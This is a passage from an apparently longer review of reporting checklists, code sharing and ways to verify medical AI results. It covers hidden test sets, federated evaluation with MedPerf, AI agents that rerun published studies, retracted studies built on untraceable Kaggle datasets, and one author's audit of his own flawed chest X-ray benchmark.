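TRIPOD has had less influence on radiology than CLAIM. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (2025) examined 140 studies and found that 6 cited it. The median study followed 57% of the recommendations. The median for the six that cited TRIPOD was 64%, but that difference could easily be chance. Even unusually careful teams often work without a reporting guideline. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025) reviewed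 56 articles on cancer models that had passed an external test and found that 48 followed none.

Randomised trials follow reporting guidelines more closely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (2024) found that the 63 trials whose journals did not require CONSORT-AI still reported a median of 90% of its items. A trial needs a written plan and often has professional staff, so the researchers have most of the required details before they start writing. Researchers who use archived scans may have to reconstruct those details.

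TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI are newer, and evidence on how closely authors follow them is only beginning to appear. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), published online that December, provides a scoring system that reviewers can use to measure adherence.

### Code sharing and TRIPOD+AI

The largest test of whether a reporting checklist is associated with different behaviour looked at code sharing. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) collected papers that had cited either version of TRIPOD by August 2025. It excluded those that were not openly available or did not develop, update or validate a prediction model, which left 3,967 papers. A language model then searched these for statements about code and for links. On 500 papers that two people also read, the model retrieved the links with 92.3% accuracy.

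Only 482 of the papers (12.2%) shared code. This count is generous because it includes 75 papers that said their code was in a supplement and 27 with links to sites that Sounack and colleagues' software could not read. The team downloaded and inspected the other 380 repositories (online folders of project code).

In 2025, code sharing was much more common among papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI (30 of 101, or 29.7%) than among those that cited only the 2015 version (42 of 356, or 11.8%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 27 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. TRIPOD+AI includes an item on code, but the 2015 checklist does not.

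The comparison does not prove that the item caused the code sharing, because authors chose which version to cite. Those who adopt a new guideline within 16 months probably follow debates about open science and may have shared their code anyway. Teams that use machine learning may also cite TRIPOD+AI more often than teams that use regression, and their code-sharing habits differ. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that study type and journal may partly explain the gap.

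The yearly totals are another reason for caution. The share of all papers with code rose only from 14.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, which is within chance. If the checklist had caused the whole 18-point gap, its spread to about a quarter of the papers should have raised the 2025 share by roughly four points compared with a year in which nobody cited it. Papers that cited only the old version shared code less often in 2025 than all papers did in 2024, perhaps because teams already inclined to share had moved to the new checklist. However, the numbers are too small to rule out a real effect, and some 2024 papers already cited TRIPOD+AI, so the expected rise from 2024 is less than four points.

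The wording of item 18f also limits what it can achieve, because it requires only details of whether the analysis code is available. A paper that states "the code is not available" meets it in full. CLAIM goes further: under the explanation of item 43, authors should deposit all their code in a public repository.

Sounack and colleagues then had the language model check each repository for features that help another person run the code.

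| Feature | Share of the 380 repositories |
|---|---|
| A README file, which introduces the code | 80.5% |
| A README that explains the purpose and expected output | 52.1% |
| A list of the other software the code needs | 37.6% |
| The same list with version numbers | 21.6% |
| Data or a sample of data | 37.1% |
| A licence that tells others how they may use the code | 35.3% |
| Automatic tests | 3.9% |
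| Fixed random seeds (286 repositories with random steps) | 64.3% |

The 37.1% of repositories with any data amount to 141 repositories, or 3.6% of the 3,967 papers. Without version numbers, code that worked in 2023 may fail or give slightly different results a few years later. The second row is a rough figure because the model's judgements agreed less well with human readers on more subjective features, such as whether the documentation was adequate, than on whether a file existed.

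None of these features shows that the code runs. Sounack and colleagues did not try to run the code, but they cite an attempt to rerun thousands of notebooks linked to biomedical papers, in which 5.3% ran from start to finish.

Their review is the first stage in developing TRIPOD-Code, and its authors include Collins and Moons, who lead the TRIPOD guidelines. The next stages are a Delphi survey of at least 200 invited people, in which an item needs 70% agreement to go forward, and a consensus meeting of about 15 participants plus the executive committee. The checklist will probably cover software versions, licences and testing. Pollard and colleagues also recommend that teams with private data supply synthetic or demonstration data, so that outsiders can at least see how the code behaves.

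### Objections to checklists

One complaint about reporting guidelines is that there are too many. *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence* (2024) found 26 guidelines, 12 of them each limited to a single field such as dermatology or dental research. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (2025) lists at least eight reporting or appraisal tools from 2020 alone, including both CLAIM and MI-CLAIM. A paper on diagnosing tumours from MRI could reasonably come under all of CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, which together have 144 entries, counting sub-items separately. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) names the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use.

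*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) gives the usual reason for having several checklists, that they serve different purposes and are not interchangeable. Collins and colleagues reduced the number of choices by writing one checklist for both regression and machine learning. They also let authors put details in a supplement or refer to a published protocol, which helps with word limits but not with overlap. For example, all three checklists include confidence intervals, so authors who complete all three record the same page number three times with no benefit.

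A more serious objection is that authors can complete a checklist without checking anything. Wu and colleagues point out that users may enter faulty information and that a checklist does not help validate a method. Many teams also reuse unaudited preprocessing code from earlier studies, so they can fill in a form honestly without knowing that the code causes data leakage. In the review of 140 radiology studies, only one paper included a completed TRIPOD checklist, and the reviewers found that this paper followed 52% of the recommendations, less than the median paper.

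Both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI now call for the page or line where each fact appears, and CLAIM also encourages authors to explain every "no" and "not applicable". These rules make careless answers easier to catch. The completed STARD-AI form cited above, for a study of a sound-based diagnostic test, gives a location for most entries but leaves 9 of 48 blank, including the intended sample size, the error analysis, and the availability of data and code. An editor could easily see what to ask for. Page numbers help an editor find a statement such as "we split the data by patient", but the editor cannot tell whether it is true without the patient data.

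Critics also object that a flawed study can report everything a checklist asks for. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting infection around dental implants, found an average CLAIM compliance of 73.3%, above the typical figure for the field. Yet none of the studies it reviewed had an external test and only one justified its sample size, so the compliance figure is not a reliable measure of their quality.

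Collins and colleagues reply that their checklist sets out minimum reporting and does not prescribe how to develop a model. They add that poor reporting can hide flaws in a study's design, which could harm patients if a hospital used the model. The radiomics papers that oversampled before the split support this second point, because Demircioğlu could identify the fault only in papers that reported the order of their steps. But those papers had already passed peer review with the fault described in the text. Full reporting therefore helps only if a reader recognises the fault, and a risk-of-bias tool is more useful to a reviewer for that than a completed checklist.

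Checklists can also miss a detail that another team needs, as Gryska's failed attempt to rebuild a published method showed. The umbrella review of CLAIM suggests giving more weight to the most important items and dropping those that readers interpret differently. The weighting would help with patient overlap, which can add 30 points to an accuracy score but counts the same as the funding source in a compliance percentage.

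### What journals and conferences require

Few medical journals require an AI reporting checklist. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) examined the instructions to authors of 100 journals and found that 97 mentioned AI but only one endorsed an AI-specific reporting guideline. That journal required CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial protocols, neither of which applies to an accuracy study on archived scans. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (2026) also found only one journal with such a requirement. Most of the policies it describes concern authors' use of AI in writing their papers. It cites a 2023 count in which 2 of 117 radiology journals included AI reporting guidelines.

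Advising authors to consult a reporting guideline, without requiring it, seems to have little effect. The journal *European Radiology* advised authors in its instructions to consult the TRIPOD guideline, and 4 of its 96 prognostic studies cited it. *Radiology* did not mention TRIPOD in its instructions, and 2 of its 42 studies cited it.

The 65 randomised trials of AI provide evidence that requirements do better. In the table, CONSORT 2010 is the general trial checklist, which has no items on AI.

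| Median share of items reported | CONSORT 2010 required (30 trials) | Not required (35 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| General trial items | 92% | 81% |
| Items specific to AI | 86% | 79% |

The second row is a useful control. CONSORT 2010 does not contain the AI items, yet trials in journals that required it also reported more of them. Some of the 11-point gap in the first row is therefore probably due to stricter editors or more experienced authors, and the requirement itself may account for only a few points. Two of the trials appeared in journals that required CONSORT-AI itself. Both reported every item, but two trials are too few to support a firm conclusion.

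Differences are larger for code requirements. Among journals with more than ten papers in the review by Sounack and colleagues, 17 of 71 had no paper that shared code. Code-sharing rates were highest in *Nature Communications* (71.4% of 14 papers), *npj Digital Medicine* (57.1% of 28), and *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine* (52.6% of 19 each). All four give authors guidance on sharing code. The editors of *npj Digital Medicine* "reserve the right to decline the manuscript if important code is unavailable", and the two PLOS journals expect authors to release software without restrictions on publication.

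Wu and colleagues found that papers at two conferences on machine learning in health care, CHIL and ML4H, linked to code more often than papers at a third, MLHC. They suggest that stricter sharing rules may be the reason. At least 58% of recent MLHC papers had no code link in the main text.

These comparisons are confounded, because journals and conferences with strict rules also attract computational teams that are used to releasing code. A before-and-after study of one journal that introduced a requirement would be stronger evidence. Still, the gaps between journals are large, and advice without enforcement had no visible effect in *European Radiology*. Requirements probably increase sharing, at least where editors can reject papers that don't comply.

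Sharing may also earn authors more citations. Wu and colleagues found that papers that used public data and released code received on average 110% more citations than papers that did neither. The difference may simply arise because well-known teams do both more often. Wu and colleagues also concede that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap so much that an individual researcher might not notice any benefit.

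Higher rates of sharing did not go with better repositories, however. No journal was consistently best on the features Sounack and colleagues checked, and *PLOS Digital Health*, which had the highest average, was only 11.9% above the overall figure. An editor can confirm within a minute that a link opens, but running the code takes much longer, and the editor may have no data to run it on if the patient data are private.

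## Ways to verify a result without publishing patient data

A hospital that can't publish its scans can still let outsiders check parts of its work. It could release as little as a file with one row per test patient, or as much as the records themselves, for approved researchers to download. Outsiders can find different errors with each option.

### A file of predictions and a list of splits

For each test patient, a team could publish an invented code, the network's score, the label and a few details such as age band and scanner. Critics of Google's breast screening system asked for much the same. A reader could then recalculate the AUC, try other cutoffs and reweight the results to match another clinic's case mix. The list of patient codes in each split, suggested earlier, would let readers check whether any patient appears in more than one split.

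Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found an error that only a file of case-level results could reveal. He was auditing his own pilot study, in which AI models wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray examinations. The file had a column for each of ten combinations of model and prompt, with a right-or-wrong entry for each of 14 findings per examination, but some entries were missing. His original program deleted the gaps in each column and then compared the columns row by row, so after the first gap it could be comparing different findings or different patients. When he matched the entries by examination and finding, the number of significant differences between pairs of combinations rose from 18 to 20 out of 45.

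The paper described the examinations as coming from the official test set, but the selection program also accepted validation examinations, and the saved list did not record which set each one came from. Readers therefore can't check the claim from the released files.

A reader can't detect leakage or wrong labels from a prediction file alone, because recalculating the AUC gives the same flawed figure.

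### Code with invented patients

Medical teams often don't share their code, and Wu and colleagues found that papers on electronic health records share it least. A team can release its code with synthetic records, which have the same format as the real ones but don't describe real patients. Outsiders can then check whether the program runs and the order of its steps.

Researchers could also give the synthetic patients random diagnoses. A pipeline that oversamples or selects features before splitting the data into training and test sets will score far above chance, as it did on the random points in the preterm birth work, while a sound pipeline will score about 50%. This would catch some of the most damaging errors without using real patient data. It would miss errors in the real data, such as a patient whom the hospital registered twice.

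*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that let teams with restricted data declare a partial reproduction on synthetic inputs. It was for a general machine learning conference, not a medical one. Authors stated which command would reproduce each table and figure, and whether it would do so fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then ran the code, and people reviewed each problem it reported before it went to the authors.

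Across 36 papers, the agent's checks succeeded for 48 of 133 results. Of the 85 that failed, 68 led to no request because the failures had causes such as restricted data or a long running time. The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, and further checks supported closing all of them, although some results remained unreproduced. Dong and colleagues also found that the authors' declarations influenced the agent's judgements. A careful declaration spares authors pointless requests, but a team could also use one to steer the agent away from a weakness.

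### Trained models that others can test

Given the trained model, another hospital can test it on its own patients and look for shortcuts, for example by scoring the model separately on each scanner.

*Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Complications* used data on stroke patients from a German registry covering 155 hospitals, though it did not involve deep networks trained on scans. The team put its code, trained models and step-by-step instructions online so that anyone could generate predictions for new patients. It offered the patient data only to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results, and required a written agreement and permission from the local ethics board.

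A released model lets outsiders test the claim but not the published figure, because a lower score elsewhere may only reflect different patients.

A trained model can also compromise patient privacy, because a model inversion attack can use it to reconstruct parts of its training data. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, treat this as an open risk and leave the defence to the model's owner. One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each patient's influence on the model, but usually lowers accuracy.

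### Hidden test sets

In a hidden test, an independent organiser holds the test patients' labels and scores each team's models against them. Competitions have used this design for years, and recent medical ones vary in how much they let teams see.

- *TriALS* (2026), a competition on outlining liver tumours on CT, had teams submit whole programs, which the organisers ran on identical computers. Each team could make three validation submissions and one final test submission per task. Teams linked to the organisers could take part but not win.
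- In the chest X-ray competition that *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes, teams received the test images and had about two weeks to send in at most five sets of predictions. They saw no scores until the end.
- *Designing UNICORN* (2026) covers 20 tasks in pathology, radiology and medical text, with private data for validation. Each team could make up to six successful validation submissions per task.
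- *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese testing service for medical AI, keeps the labels on its server, changes the test questions and limits how often developers can submit.

When the test labels are hidden, teams can't train on them, and their scores can be ranked because every team is tested on the same patients. But a team that receives the test images, as in the chest X-ray competition, could in principle ask a doctor to label them.

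Repeated scoring also gradually reveals the test labels. Suppose a test has 100 patients with yes-or-no diagnoses, and a team without a model submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers. A typical set will score about four percentage points above or below 50%. The team reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote for each patient. The combined answers will be right for about 79% of the test patients, though they are useless for anyone else. With five submissions, this method yields about 57%, and with 100 submissions on a test of 1,000 patients, about 60%. Limiting submissions and using large test sets both reduce the effect, and hiding the scores until submissions close prevents it.

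Honest teams cause a milder version of the problem when they keep whichever changes raise their score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The value of a hidden test also depends on which patients it includes. If the ill and healthy patients were imaged on different scanners, a network could pass by recognising which one was used, and outsiders who can't see the images would have trouble noticing.

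### Sending the model to the hospitals

Many hospitals won't give their patients' scans even to a test organiser. In federated evaluation, the organiser sends the models to the hospitals, so the scans stay where they are. Karargyris and colleagues built MedPerf, an open platform for federated evaluation, with contributors from more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals.

1. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patient representatives, defines the medical task, the patients to include, the labelling method and the metrics.
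2. The committee supplies three programs, each packaged so that it runs the same way on different computers. The first prepares the data, the second is an example model and the third calculates the scores. MedPerf's administrator approves the benchmark.
3. Each hospital labels its patients and runs the preparation program on them, which also checks for corrupted data. The hospital registers the dataset by sending summary statistics, if it consents, and the committee approves it.
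4. Developers package their trained models in the same way. MedPerf tests that each one works with the benchmark, and the committee approves it.
5. The hospital downloads a model, reviews it for safety and runs it on the prepared scans.
6. The scoring program compares the predictions with the labels. The hospital looks at the results and decides whether to upload them.
7. The platform combines the results and releases them under the committee's rules.

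The largest use of MedPerf that Karargyris and colleagues report was a 2022 competition on outlining brain tumours, which ran 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents. In their smaller pilots on outlining brain tumours and the pancreas, public datasets stood in for hospital data, while a pilot on surgical videos used private data. Participants complained of sparse documentation, poor error messages and too little information about each dataset.

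This design removes one cause of the falling scores described earlier, because every hospital prepares its scans with the same program. A hospital that published an accuracy of 95% could also register its test patients and let other developers' models run on them, which would rank the models on the same patients and labels without releasing any scans. But MedPerf could not detect whether the hospital had trained its own model on some of those patients.

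In the sixth step, a hospital sees its results before it decides whether to share them, so it could withhold a low score for its own product. Each hospital also labels its own data, so a low score at one site may reflect its readers' labels rather than the model. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents another platform, adds that MedPerf only partly handles differences in how hospitals record the same information. It also points out that outsiders can't explore the data, since the hospitals must run every benchmark. The models still leave their owners' control, so model inversion remains possible. Karargyris and colleagues propose standard terms of use that forbid it, which would also replace data agreements that often take months to negotiate.

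### Databases for approved researchers

Controlled access gives outside researchers the most information, because they work with the records themselves. PhysioNet, the best-known example, distributes the MIMIC databases of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. According to Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, the data are free, but researchers must sign a data use agreement and complete a privacy course. The 2020 release, MIMIC-IV, covers more than 65,000 intensive care admissions.

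Anyone who meets these conditions can repeat a study from the raw records, redraw the split or retrain with new seeds. The conditions also cover anything researchers derive from the data. *M4Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on hospital records, therefore cannot release its prepared databases or the agents' row-by-row outputs, and anyone who wants to check the data needs their own approval. Kozłowski's X-rays also came from PhysioNet, so his public files leave out the table that revealed his pairing error.

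PhysioNet's guidance also limits which AI services researchers may use on the records. The provider must not keep the data, train on it or let staff read it. Using an AI agent to check a study based on these records therefore requires a service with those guarantees.

MIMIC's data come largely from one hospital, so a model that does well on them may still fail elsewhere. The database also helps verify only the studies that use it. For a study of another hospital's private scans to be checked the same way, that hospital would have to deposit its scans under similar terms.

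### AI agents that rerun published studies

In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents could rerun a study once its materials were available. *ClaroAI-Bench* comes closest to medical deep learning. It uses 35 papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 33 of them computational, on subjects from genomics to imaging and patient records. The agent had to find the data and code, rebuild the software environment, run the analysis and compare the results with the paper. Claude Code, with all its tools, reproduced 20 of the 33 (60.6%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 76%). A simpler agent with only a command line reproduced none. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high for reproduced results as papers with restricted materials.

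*RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine learning papers in general and grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| Released | Papers reproduced by the strongest agent overall |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code | 12% |

Another agent did slightly better on the papers without code, at 15%. Better models will probably raise all these rates, but they still can't rerun a test without access to the patient data.

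Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, reported a higher rate for epidemiological studies that used SEER, a large US cancer registry, to examine how common cancers are and how long patients survive. Their agent reproduced 77.4% of the 2,190 separate claims they extracted from 20 papers. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

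Of the 420 claims that the agent failed to reproduce, Liu and colleagues traced 251 (59.8%) to the data, 48 to the agent's errors and 47 to papers that did not specify the analysis well enough. The registry had dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, so some older patient groups no longer exist in their original form. A database that changes must therefore keep its old versions, or studies that used them become impossible to repeat.

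They counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one. That standard is loose for a deep learning paper, since an AUC of 0.86 would count as a reproduction of 0.90.

### Open data that nobody can trace

All these methods assume that the data describe real patients. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two public Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on them. Both datasets contain tables of patient details, not scans.

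A team led by QUT, an Australian university, checked both datasets against nine items on data sources from the TRIPOD+AI checklist and reported a score of 0 out of 9 (QUT, 2026). Nothing showed when, where, why or how the data were collected. The contents were also suspicious. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the files had thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Some papers did name a source, but the sources differed. Two credited clinics in Bangladesh, and another credited a consulting firm's records.

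An outsider could easily download one of these datasets and reproduce a published accuracy exactly, but this would not be evidence about stroke if the patients were invented. A private hospital dataset is better in this respect because the hospital can trace each scan to a patient, although readers have to trust the hospital on this.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cited one. Another 11 were part of computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still online when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. The models also appeared in 86 review articles, whose readers would have little reason to look up the original data.

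QUT had counted seven retractions by 10 July 2026. When Gibson and the statistician Adrian Barnett raised concerns about one of the papers, an author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper because its authors could not provide information about the data's source or accuracy.

The same group then looked at a Kaggle collection of photographs supposedly of stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, and others showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had used the photographs to train a stroke detector. Kaggle did not act on Barnett's complaint that the collection was "scientific nonsense". According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, he then matched four of the photographs to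 an article in a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle took the collection down after the journal complained about copyright.

The stroke table stayed online. A July preprint justified using it by citing more than 100 earlier papers, a figure taken from Barnett's own criticism. Kaggle says it relies on uploaders to describe their data, and that synthetic datasets are legitimate for practice but not as evidence for medical decisions. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more Kaggle datasets, because two tables and a photo collection are too few to show how common the problem is.

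### Released files that did not match the paper

Even when the patients are real and the files are public, a team may not have run the experiment its paper describes. Kozłowski found problems in his chest X-ray benchmark in July 2026, and his pairing error was the smallest of them. The study was meant to compare prompts A and B on five model families, which required 300 reports.

All 60 reports from the Claude family came from a third prompt, although their files were labeled A and B. One part of the program had loaded the default prompt before another part set the replacement, so the replacement had no effect. Four of the 30 X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed. The 30 examinations came from 28 patients, and one was a side view, although the paper described only frontal ones. Three reports were missing or empty, and two of those were logged as successful.

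Another language model had turned the reports into labels, and nobody had checked those labels against human readers. The model received only the first 4,000 characters of five long reports. The conclusions also depended on how the program scored the labels. Leaving out the category "No Finding" reversed which prompt looked better for one model family, and counting uncertain findings as positive did the same for another.

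Kozłowski could correct the arithmetic, but the comparison of prompts on Claude had never taken place. He went through the study's claims one by one.

| Original claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt B reduces invented findings | Withdrawn | Nobody had checked the reports against the images |
| Ranking of the five model families | Withdrawn | No record of exact model versions, and no valid common images or clinical reference standard |
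| Effect of the prompts on Claude | Withdrawn | Both conditions used the same third prompt |
| Model size, or being open or proprietary, explains performance | Withdrawn | The benchmark was invalid and companies had not published model sizes |
| The released files reproduce the paper | Withdrawn | Names, statistics and figures were out of date |
| The recalculated statistics | Kept with restrictions | They describe the stored labels, not medical accuracy |

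Readers of the public archive could not have found the prompt error because the archive did not include the code that sent requests to the models. It also still contained old results and model names after Kozłowski had corrected the manuscript.

He proposes that programs record a digital fingerprint of every image and prompt when they send it, and stop if two conditions that should differ have the same fingerprint. His release includes 36 automatic tests of this kind, which all pass on synthetic records, but he has not tried the full scheme on a new study. He audited only one small project, which was his own, so the case shows that such mismatches happen but not how often.
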